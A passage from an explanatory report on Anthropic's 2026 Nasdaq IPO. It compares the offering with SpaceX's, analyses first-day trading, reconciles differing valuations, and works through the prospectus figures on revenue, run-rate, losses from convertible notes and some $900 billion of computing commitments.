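The buyers had agreed to buy $26 billion of shares, with the number of shares depending on the price. That amount was already planned when the price range was $70 to $78, and the final share count is almost exactly $26 billion divided by $83. At $78, the same money would have bought about 333 million shares.

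The placement is poor evidence of what investors in general thought Anthropic was worth, because all seven buyers make chips or memory or run cloud data centres. They stand to gain from Anthropic's spending on computing as well as from its share price, whereas a fund manager who bought in the IPO had only the share price to consider. For the same reason, the $26 billion should not be counted when comparing IPO sizes, although Constantin calls the combined $107.3 billion the largest listing on record.

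Amazon was not among the buyers, even though it owns nearly 15% of Anthropic, slightly more than Google's stake of about 14%. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) gives Bloomberg's figures for both stakes.

### Was it larger than SpaceX's IPO?

Anthropic's IPO was about 8% larger than SpaceX's, whether or not one counts the over-allotment shares:

| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
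|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $135 | $83 |
| Basic offering | $75.0 billion | $81.3 billion |
| With the over-allotment option | $86.2 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Valuation at the IPO price | $1.77 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade | 11% above the IPO price | 34% above |
| First close | 19% above | 17% above |

The percentage gap is the same on both measures because each company gave its underwriters an option over an extra 15%, and the underwriters used it in full. Comparing Anthropic's basic offering of $81.3 billion with SpaceX's final total of $86.2 billion would wrongly put SpaceX ahead. On 18 November, SpaceX could still have kept the record for money raised after all options, but Anthropic took it when its offering closed two days later.

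No other IPO raised nearly as much. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) ranks the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix third, with $26.5 billion in July, and the oil company Saudi Aramco fourth, with $25.6 billion in 2019. Aramco's total later rose to $29.4 billion when its banks used their own option, so the order of those two also depends on whether the option is counted. Anthropic's private placement alone was about as large as either IPO.

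SpaceX remains ahead by valuation, and Oreskovic ranks Anthropic second. Valuations are harder to compare than money raised, but this ranking is safe because even the highest figure reported for Anthropic at its IPO price, $1.5 trillion, is well below SpaceX's $1.77 trillion.

### Who could buy, and who could sell

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the IPO shares for retail investors (individuals who buy through ordinary brokerage accounts), according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. If retail investors received the full 20% of all 1.127 billion shares, they got about 225 million shares, worth $18.7 billion at the offer price. The actual allocation may have been smaller.

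Anthropic also offered individual investors a version of the road show. Its IPO website carried a letter from the founders, instructions for taking part and an eleven-chapter video. The video covers Anthropic's products, safety research, approach to computing and financial model, with a chapter each on three customers, Bristol Myers Squibb, Accenture and AIG. It gave small investors access closer to that of the institutions, which had been meeting Anthropic's executives since July, but no chance to ask questions.

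Individuals who were allocated shares at $83 had gained 17% by the first evening, while those who missed out and bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost 13%.

Lock-ups limited sales by existing holders, but Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day, Dina reports. Such early releases have become fairly common in large technology listings. They let employees raise cash, often for tax bills on their stock, and spread insiders' sales over a longer period, so fewer shares reach the market when the main lock-up ends.

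The exception also meant that staff could add to the supply of stock from the IPO on the first day, although reports on the day's trading do not show how much they sold. By then, investors held all 1.127 billion IPO shares, including the over-allotment. Those shares were about 6% of the company, counting every share that could exist, and between 8% and 9% of the shares already issued.

### The first day of trading

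Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, rang the opening bell at Nasdaq on 19 November. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the stocks on the exchange, rose 1.5% just after the open. Traders were already betting on Anthropic's price through perpetual futures, contracts that follow a price without giving ownership of the shares. Their prices implied a gain of about 25% over the offer price, and unofficial "grey" markets had earlier implied 27%.

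The opening auction ended shortly before noon in New York with a first price of $111.50, 34% above the offer price and well above what either market had predicted. The shares then rose as high as $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Within about half an hour of the first trade, they had fallen close to $97, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They traded around $95 in the early afternoon and closed at $97.17.

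The wider market also fell that day. The Nasdaq Composite closed down 2.3%, and the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about the outlook for AI. This probably explains some of Anthropic's drop from $111.50, but most of the drop came so soon after the first trade that the opening price was probably too high. The auction had matched eager buyers with the few holders who were willing or able to sell at that moment, and the price fell as more sellers came in.

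SpaceX's shares ended their first day with almost the same gain as Anthropic's. They opened 11% above the offer price, a smaller jump than Anthropic's, and rose to close 19% above it. SpaceX's buyers did better over the first day than Anthropic's did.

If Anthropic and its co-founders had sold their 1.127 billion shares at the first closing price, which was $14.17 higher than the offer price, they would have raised another $16.0 billion. The equivalent figure for SpaceX, including the option shares, is $16.6 billion. These sums overstate what either company could have gained. A single closing price reflects one day's trades in a small fraction of the company's stock, and there might not have been orders for a billion shares at $97. Issuers also tend to accept some discount because investors want a reward for buying a stock with no trading history.

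Analysts disagreed widely about the shares' value. Needham, an investment bank outside the deal, began coverage on the first day with a target of $150, and the average target of the five analysts with "buy" ratings was about $116. Seaport Global's Jay Goldberg started coverage without a rating or a target. In October, the research firm New Constructs had said that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. Needham's target implies a value of about $2.7 trillion, counting all potential shares, which is nearly 19 times as much. Such wide disagreement made large price swings likely.

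### Why published market values differ so much

On the evening of 19 November, readers could find two very different values for the same company at the same closing price. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave $1.3 trillion, while The Straits Times gave roughly $1.75 trillion. A market value is the share price multiplied by a number of shares, so dividing each published value by its price shows how many shares the source counted:

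| Source and moment | Price | Published value | Implied number of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaOne, IPO price, "fully diluted" | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | 18.1 billion |
| The Straits Times, first trade | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion | 18.0 billion |
| The Straits Times, first close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | 18.0 billion |
| AsiaOne, IPO price, "non-diluted" | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | 13.3 billion |
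| Bhuiyan, first close | $97.00 | $1.3 trillion | 13.4 billion |
| MarketWatch, 3 December | $121.04 | $1.58 trillion | 13.1 billion |

Some sources give a total of about 18 billion shares, and the rest give about 13 billion. Small differences within each group come from rounding.

According to AsiaOne, the fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion includes securities that can become ordinary shares later, such as stock options and restricted stock, which mostly belong to employees. The non-diluted value of $1.1 trillion excludes them. The difference of about $400 billion is very large for employee awards alone. Anthropic has also issued convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares, and these may account for part of it.

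The share classes are a second possible explanation. Anthropic has five, but the founders' Class F, the trust's Class T and the employees' Class E carry no economic rights, so including them would not change the company's value. Classes A and N have equal economic rights, so a full valuation has to count both. But only Class A trades on Nasdaq, and some data services multiply the share price by the number of Class A shares alone.

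Leaving out Class N shares could produce a gap of about the same size. The lower count omits roughly 27% of the fully diluted shares. Amazon and Google together own about 29% of Anthropic, and the S-1 describes the holders of Class N as mainly strategic business partners. If most of their stock is Class N, a count of Class A shares alone would also come to around 13 billion. The published values fit both explanations. AsiaOne's explanation is more likely for the IPO figures because it names the securities that account for the difference, but MarketWatch's source may have used either method.

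The higher count is more useful for most purposes. Private funding rounds usually value a company on a fully diluted basis, so the $1.5 trillion at the IPO is comparable with May's $965 billion. It is about 55% higher, and part of the increase is the new cash. The lower count is closer to the usual meaning of market capitalisation for a listed company, which covers only existing shares, so it is better for comparing Anthropic with companies such as Apple or Microsoft.

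The choice of share count affects Anthropic's valuation more than several days of trading did. At its first trade, the company was worth more than $2 trillion on the higher count and about $1.5 trillion on the lower one. At the 3 December close, it was worth about $2.2 trillion on the higher count, compared with MarketWatch's figure of $1.58 trillion.

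## What did the prospectus show about revenue, profit and losses?

Anthropic recorded revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, thirteen times as much as in the same months of 2025, and an operating loss of $1.26 billion, about 4% of revenue. Its net loss was $104 billion, but Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements.

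Anthropic added third-quarter figures to the S-1 in an amendment on 2 November, and run-rate revenue for October in another on 10 November. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* gives the same nine-month revenue after the pricing, so Anthropic does not seem to have revised the third quarter before it sold the shares. The nine-month accounts are unaudited, as Rijo notes, which is normal for interim figures.

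### How fast revenue grew, and how much it slowed

Anthropic's annual revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million the following year and $4.6 billion the year after that, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). It therefore grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025. Some of the quarterly figures come from the S-1 and others from investor documents that Bloomberg saw in August, which Fortune (2026) reported:

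| Quarter | Revenue ($ billions) | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | about 0.37 | – |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | about 110% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | about 2.1 | about 50% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | about 130% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% |

The approximate revenue figures come from subtracting the known quarters from the half-year and full-year totals. In early October, the press had reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, slightly less than the $16.96 billion in the amended S-1.

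Revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in one quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. Lower prices explain a little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would have been about 52%. Mowshowitz puts more weight on competition, saying that customers disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

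Some slowing was inevitable, because four more quarters of 144% growth would have taken revenue to about $1.6 trillion a year by mid-2027. One slower quarter also doesn't establish a trend. Growth had already dropped to about 50% at the end of 2025, and revenue then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters.

Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus: "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates." It added that revenue might not grow at all. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026), the October filing contained no outlook for the fourth quarter, no growth guidance for 2027 and no estimate of the size of the market.

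### Why the run-rate exceeds recorded revenue

By the road show, Anthropic was reporting run-rate revenue of about $81 billion as of 31 October. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, which covers 364 days, and adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. If usage still supplied about 80% of sales, as it did in the first half, the $81 billion would reflect about $5.0 billion in usage fees over 28 days and about $1.35 billion in subscription fees over a month.

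A run-rate exceeds recorded revenue whenever a company is growing. If a company takes in $1 billion in January and its monthly revenue grows by 10% a month, it takes in $2.85 billion in December. Multiplied by 12, that gives a run-rate of $34.2 billion. Its accounts for the year show only $21.4 billion, because they include the smaller revenue of earlier months.

Anthropic grew much faster than that. In *Anthropic*, a research note for the private-markets data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) puts the company's run-rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice the revenue it recorded that year. Its $81 billion run-rate in October 2026 was also more than twice the roughly $35 billion in revenue it recorded in the twelve months to September.

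The gap is much smaller when the two measures cover similar periods. Ehsan calculates a run-rate of about $71 billion at the end of September, and third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion. On these figures, the run-rate rose 14% in October, almost exactly the average monthly growth of recorded revenue in the third quarter. Mowshowitz had expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. One month at the third-quarter pace is too little to confirm that, but growth had not slowed further.

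The run-rate has weaknesses even as a measure of current sales. Nobody outside the company has verified it, and holidays can distort it. It multiplies 28 days of sales by thirteen, so an unusually busy period inflates it. It can also include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn* (Dina, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the nine months to September, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic would lose some of that revenue by enforcing its rules more strictly.

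The way sales through cloud partners are counted affects recorded revenue as well as the run-rate. Many customers buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, and the partner keeps part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20. A company that counts the sale "gross" records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while one that counts it "net" records $80 of revenue. The profit is the same, but the gross method makes the company look larger and its profit margin thinner.

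Anthropic counts some cloud sales gross, while OpenAI counts certain ones net, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Futurum Group therefore advised investors to work from net revenue. The prospectus shows that Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half. If that includes the cloud partners' share of sales, counting net would lower first-half revenue by at most a fifth. In June, Rolfes suggested that Anthropic's "real" revenue might be $25 billion to $35 billion when its run-rate was $47 billion. Gross counting alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap, and Rolfes's estimate also left out revenue from Amazon and Google themselves.

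### One profitable quarter

The second quarter of 2026 was Anthropic's only profitable one in seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The first-quarter figures below come from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year:

| $ billions | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 | 33.24 |
| Operating expenses | 6.40 | 10.58 | 17.52 | 34.50 |
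| Operating result | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 | −1.26 |
| Adjusted operating result | about −0.6 | about 2.2 | 2.46 | about 4.1 |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the third-quarter loss. It used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

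The adjusted result leaves out those charges and employees' stock-based pay. On this measure Anthropic stayed profitable, but its margin fell from 19% of revenue to 15%, so the donations were not the only problem. At a 19% margin, adjusted profit would have been about $750 million higher. Anthropic blames the fall largely on short-term computing capacity, which it expects to replace with cheaper long-term capacity.

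The adjusted figures can mislead investors because they exclude stock-based pay, which was about $1.0 billion in the third quarter, judging by the items in the adjustment. Anthropic pays this in shares instead of cash, but it is still a real cost to other shareholders because the new shares reduce their portion of the company.

Computing is by far the largest expense. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports first-half spending of $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion on staff, and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships. Anthropic thus spent 55 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue, down from ten dollars in 2023.

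*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) instead reports $2.4 billion to serve customers and $9.7 billion of computing for research and development. The $12.1 billion total is well above Franzen's figure for all computing but matches Franzen's computing and staff costs combined, so Kahn's research figure may include salaries. Franzen's figure is safer for computing alone because it agrees with the 55% that Bloomberg reported.

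Rolfes had warned in June that the second-quarter profit might not last. SpaceX was charging Anthropic a reduced fee for computing until July, so the third quarter would be the first at full price. Rolfes cited press reports that computing had cost Anthropic 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and would cost 56 cents in the second. If the first-quarter figure is right, the first-half total implies that the second-quarter figure was about 48 cents, better than the forecast. That would fit Anthropic's statement, relayed by Kahn, that it earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing. Rolfes's warning proved partly right, as the margin shrank in the third quarter but Anthropic still made an adjusted profit.

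### How Anthropic lost $80 billion on paper

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million, but its net loss was $80.7 billion. About $72.4 billion of the difference came from convertible notes and similar instruments. Anthropic records these notes at their current value, which rises with the value of the shares that lenders can exchange them for.

Suppose a company borrows $100 through a note that the lender can exchange for ten shares, worth $10 each. The shares then rise to $30. The lender could exchange the note for $300 of stock, so the company records a debt of $300 and reports the $200 increase as a loss. If it also made an operating profit of $5, it reports a net loss of $195, even though it has not paid the lender anything. When the lender exchanges the note, the company issues ten new shares and the $300 moves from its debts to its shareholders' equity.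 The company does not get the $200 back as profit, but the note can cause no more losses.

The loss has some economic meaning, because in the example the company gives up stock worth $300 for $100 in cash, which leaves its earlier shareholders with a smaller part of the business. But an IPO buyer who valued Anthropic on its fully diluted share count had already allowed for the new shares, so subtracting the $72.4 billion as well would count the same dilution twice.

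Another $8.7 billion or so of the first-half loss came from agreements under which Google and Amazon would buy notes from Anthropic. Such agreements become costly for the issuer if its value rises after the parties fix the terms, as probably happened here. The operating loss and the two financing charges total $81.8 billion, so other items, such as interest on Anthropic's cash, must have reduced the net loss by about $1.1 billion.

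Revaluation also accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. Anthropic lost $42.0 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so most of that loss was probably revaluation too. Amazon, which holds Anthropic securities, reported large gains from the same rise in their value.

Anthropic's total liabilities were $137 billion at the end of June, more than its cash and short-term investments. Much of that was presumably notes, which Anthropic could settle in shares. Mowshowitz described them in October as "already de facto converted". A lender owed $100, for example, would not ask for cash if it could receive $300 of stock.

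Notes of this kind commonly convert at or around an IPO. Any that converted when Anthropic listed are no longer debt and will cause no further losses after a final revaluation. The fourth-quarter accounts should show whether any notes remain. If any do, Anthropic's reported net result will keep changing with its share price, worsening when the shares rise.

### Cash in hand and the use of the IPO money

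Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half despite the operating loss. Stock-based pay and donated stock, which reduce profit without using cash, account for about $2.3 billion of the difference. The company attributed part of the improvement in cash flow to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. Such timing effects can reverse in a later quarter.

At the end of June, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. It had raised $141.1 billion from investors since its founding, $9.4 billion more than it still held. Mowshowitz concludes that it "has spent very little money". The difference is small for a company of this size, but $65 billion of the investment came in the May funding round, too late for Anthropic to have spent much of it.

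These figures also weaken a criticism Rolfes made in June. Rolfes judged that sceptics had the better case on capital efficiency because Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion without generating any free cash flow overall, but it turned out that Anthropic still held most of that money.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September, including an unused credit line. The IPO and private placement added $117.6 billion before fees, bringing the total to about $264 billion before any fourth-quarter spending.

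A US company must state in its prospectus how it intends to use the money it raises, but it can say as little as "general corporate purposes". Judging from Anthropic's accounts, the obvious use is computing, for which about $70 billion falls due within a year. Anthropic did not need $117.6 billion to cover its operating losses, which were small, and its operations were already bringing in cash.

### Customers who can leave

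More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 passed $1 million, and about 250 passed $10 million. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier now spent nine times as much. Rolfes had estimated 140%, with an upper limit of 170%.

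Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $8.3 billion. Losing one of them could cost the company well over $1 billion a year in revenue.

Kahn thinks the contracts are the greater danger. About 80% of first-half revenue depended on usage, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic must pay much of its future computing bill even if they leave. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter pace.

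Anthropic has responded by offering companies lower usage prices in exchange for multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which make its revenue safer. Retention of 900% suggests that few large customers wanted to leave during the boom, but it doesn't show what they would do if a rival's model became clearly better or much cheaper.

### Was Anthropic worth $1.5 trillion?

The IPO price valued Anthropic at about 42 times its revenue over the previous twelve months, but about 18.5 times its October run-rate. In May, private investors had paid 20.5 times the run-rate at the time. Since then, Anthropic's valuation had risen by 55% and its run-rate by 72%, so the shares were slightly cheaper by this measure.

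By the day of the public filing, before the third-quarter accounts appeared, investors had lowered the valuation they expected from $2 trillion in the summer to between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026).

Whether $1.5 trillion was reasonable depends mostly on revenue and margins several years from now. Rolfes's June note gives a way to calculate what a given price requires, assuming that investors want a return of 12% a year and that free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) grows by 3% a year after 2030. In 2030, the company would then be worth about eleven times that year's free cash flow. To justify the May valuation of $965 billion, it would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. If 30% to 35% of revenue were left as free cash flow, that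 would require annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion.

By the same method, a $1.5 trillion valuation requires about $190 billion to $210 billion of free cash flow and $540 billion to $700 billion of revenue. Anthropic would have to reach eight to ten times its third-quarter revenue pace in about four years. That is far slower than its recent growth. Even at 47% a quarter, its revenue would pass $300 billion a year by late 2027. But Rolfes notes that no software company has sustained, at this scale, the growth needed for even the May valuation.

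The assumed margin may be harder to reach. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay, was 15% in the third quarter, and the method assumes a free cash flow margin of at least 30%. The company would have to cut its computing costs sharply relative to sales while competitors push prices down. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research told clients that Anthropic had used capital efficiently, but that this efficiency would "be tested in coming quarters" as the company took direct control of its computing.

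Rolfes's estimates varied widely with the assumptions. In June the note valued Anthropic at $180 billion to $290 billion in a pessimistic case, $550 billion to $875 billion in a central case and $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion in an optimistic one. By early November, according to MarketWatch, Rolfes estimated $1.42 trillion, or $1.27 trillion if Anthropic spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 without matching revenue. The IPO price valued Anthropic slightly above Rolfes's November estimate, even though Rolfes thought well of the company, and so left little room for disappointing results.

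Some critics also accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results by leaving them out of the October S-1. The first public accounts ended with the profitable second quarter, but the filing included customer counts to the end of September. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic could not realistically have prepared full quarterly accounts to S-1 standard within 26 days. He added that readers could work out much of the missing information and that the results would probably appear in the next amendment.

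The third-quarter results appeared in an amendment a week later, eight days before the road show began, so investors could see them before placing orders. They were also better than Bloomberg had reported, with revenue of $16.96 billion rather than $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 15% rather than 11%. The accusation of concealment is therefore weak. Critics had better grounds to complain about unequal access, because the Financial Times had reported in early October that Anthropic was already telling investors its third-quarter revenue, while the public had to rely on leaks until 2 November.

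## How much computing power has Anthropic committed to buy, and what did it have to disclose?

In the last week of August 2026, the press reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay two cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, about $80 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that by 10 November Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments came to $900.9 billion, more than ten times as much. Almost all of this was for computing, with payments running to 2045. Roughly a quarter of the money depends on conditions that suppliers may not meet or falls under contracts that can still be ended, so Anthropic may not have to pay the full amount.

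### The Nscale and Lambda deals

Nscale is a London company that rents out AI computing capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, reported on 26 August that Anthropic would pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for capacity in West Virginia. The report came weeks before Nscale's own stock market listing. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, puts the capacity at 460 megawatts of electric power for the site's chips.

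On 31 August, Reuters reported a $35 billion deal between Anthropic and Lambda, a Nvidia-backed American cloud provider. The story, which CNA published as *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026), relied on one unnamed person. Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, was developing the data centre in Nueces County, Texas. Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) gives its size as roughly 350 megawatts, and eNCA's *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026) reports that both contracts last six years.

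On these figures, Anthropic would pay Nscale about $16.3 million a year per megawatt and Lambda about $16.7 million. The similar prices make the reports more credible, and the public filing later supported them. Kahn found at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the filing, including $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That leaves about $85 billion for Nscale and Lambda, slightly more than the press had reported.

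But investors could not see the terms in August. Anthropic's S-1 was still in confidential review, Lambda was a private company, and the people who described the deals to reporters gave little beyond price, location and length. The terms made the $80 billion less firm than the headlines suggested. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter analysis of the November filing, that $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building. Nscale only has to use its "best efforts" to find financing.

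### When a contract has to be public

A private company generally has no duty to publish its contracts, but once it files an S-1, it must attach some of them as exhibits and describe its larger obligations in the text. The SEC's rule on exhibits, Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, requires a company to attach material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business. It may leave out ordinary contracts, however large, unless they are contracts with insiders, contracts on which the business substantially depends, large purchases or sales of property and equipment, or material property leases.

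SpaceX had to defend its use of this rule during its own IPO. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that on 29 May SEC staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing its Anthropic agreements as exhibits. SpaceX replied that renting out computing capacity was ordinary business and that it did not substantially depend on Anthropic. It argued that it could easily find other customers because computing capacity was scarce, and that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

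The argument about notice has since weakened. In the third quarter, SpaceX received 34.5% of its revenue, about $5.03 billion, from a "Customer B" that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Neither side can now give notice before January 2027. SpaceX's other argument still holds as long as computing remains scarce.

As a buyer, Anthropic faced the same test. A company can substantially depend on a contract that supplies most of what it needs, but Anthropic spreads its purchases across suppliers. Its $121.3 billion cloud contract with Google is about 13% of its total commitments. Anthropic could therefore argue that it depends on computing as a whole but not on any one supplier, although the category for material leases might still cover some of its data centres.

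When a company does attach a contract, it can redact terms, such as unit prices, that are not material and that it normally keeps confidential. It no longer needs the SEC's permission first, but it must mark the redactions, and SEC staff can ask for the full text. A company cannot use redaction to hide a contract's effect on its finances, because the prospectus must separately discuss material cash needs, including those from existing contracts.

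The October S-1 gave amounts for many contracts but left the overall total blank (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic added the total on 2 November, eight days before the road show.

The suppliers' own disclosures are patchy. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen ties, treating an investment and a supply contract with the same company as separate. Both sides named each other in only four. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to Anthropic as "a private company". Akamai, a cloud provider, disclosed an $11.6 billion contract that does not appear by name in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic's business is more material to Akamai than to Alphabet, because the Akamai contract is worth about 39% of Akamai's revenue each year and Google's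 contract is worth about 4% of Alphabet's.

The SEC's rules on disclosing dealings with large shareholders apply only to holders of voting stock. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so their business relationships with Anthropic, which are among its most important, fall outside the section of the prospectus on such dealings.

### The known contracts

Anthropic buys computing in two main ways. It rents finished capacity from cloud companies, and under a newer programme called Anthropic Direct it leases chips and puts them in dedicated data centres that partners operate. It usually commits to the building first and to most of the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. Because other companies own most of the equipment, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

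*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the chip leases run for five years and cost $125.2 billion before interest. They appear to be mainly the five-year Broadcom equipment leases that Global Data Center Hub describes. Broadcom helps design Google's AI chips, called TPUs. In April it agreed to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of them from 2027 through 2031, according to inter.capital. That same month, Anthropic committed to pay Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts.

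| Supplier | Amount | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip leases, mainly Broadcom | $125.2 billion | 5 years | Forlini |
| Google, cloud | at least $121.3 billion | about 7 years | Cape Fear Advisors |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | 10 years | Cape Fear Advisors, inter.capital |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | – | derived from Kahn |
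| Nscale | $45 billion | 6 years | eNCA |
| Lambda | $35 billion | 6 years | eNCA |
| Akamai | $11.6 billion | 7 years | Cape Fear Advisors |

The Microsoft figure is Kahn's $389.9 billion minus the amounts for Amazon, SpaceX and Google, using the October filing's $114.5 billion for Google. Google's duration is its total divided by Cape Fear Advisors' estimate of $16.5 billion a year.

The SpaceX contract has changed most since the summer. The June terms set a full rate of $1.25 billion a month. Under the terms in the October filing, the fee rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

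The table adds up to about $614 billion. Much of the rest is probably chips from AMD, which has its own conditional contract, and long agreements for buildings and power. Some of these agreements run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year and fuel costs that the supplier can pass on without a cap. 金融界's *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026) also lists a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack, which develops and runs data centres for Anthropic. Adding it to the table could count some of the same capacity twice.

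### Why the published totals range from $417 billion to $900 billion

On the day of the public filing, people who had read it reported very different totals for Anthropic's computing commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion of future leases, while Forlini gave a total of $542 billion to $567 billion and Kahn gave one of as much as $750 billion. Two days later, Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

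Much of the confusion comes from how accountants treat a promise to pay. When a company signs a lease for chips that have not arrived, it describes the lease in the notes to its accounts. Once the owner makes the chips available, the lease begins and the company records the value of the remaining rent as a liability on its balance sheet. A promise to buy cloud services usually stays in the notes until the supplier delivers them. Smalera had warned in June that how Anthropic classified its deals would determine how much its balance sheet revealed.

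The balance sheet revealed little, because few of the leases had begun. Anthropic's convertible notes were worth $130.5 billion at the end of September, after rising by nearly $22 billion in the quarter, so they probably made up about $109 billion of its $137 billion of liabilities at the end of June. That leaves less than $30 billion for everything else Anthropic owed, including any leases under way. The other commitments were in the notes, and Global Data Center Hub gives their size:

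| $ billions | End of 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 54.6 | 265.6 |
| Leases signed but not begun | 50.2 | 321.4 |
| **Total** | **104.8** | **587.0** |
| Added after 30 June | – | about 245 |

The June total and the later additions add up to about $832 billion. Some of the filing's measures overlap, so the true figure was somewhat lower, which fits Mowshowitz's estimate.

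The $417 billion covers only part of this. Forlini dates those deals to 31 December 2025, but Anthropic's commitments on that day were only about $105 billion. The figure more likely covers agreements signed after that date, which companies list in a note to their annual accounts. It probably includes purchase contracts as well as leases, since all the leases that had not yet begun in June totaled only $321.4 billion. It would then leave out the older commitments and most of the $245 billion that Anthropic added from July.

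Forlini's and Kahn's totals also include spending that Anthropic left out of its table of commitments because the amounts were not fixed. The company expected to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. Forlini added this range to the $417 billion. Kahn's $750 billion is almost exactly the sum of the $475 billion of cloud purchases, the $125.2 billion of chip leases and the $150 billion at the top of the range.

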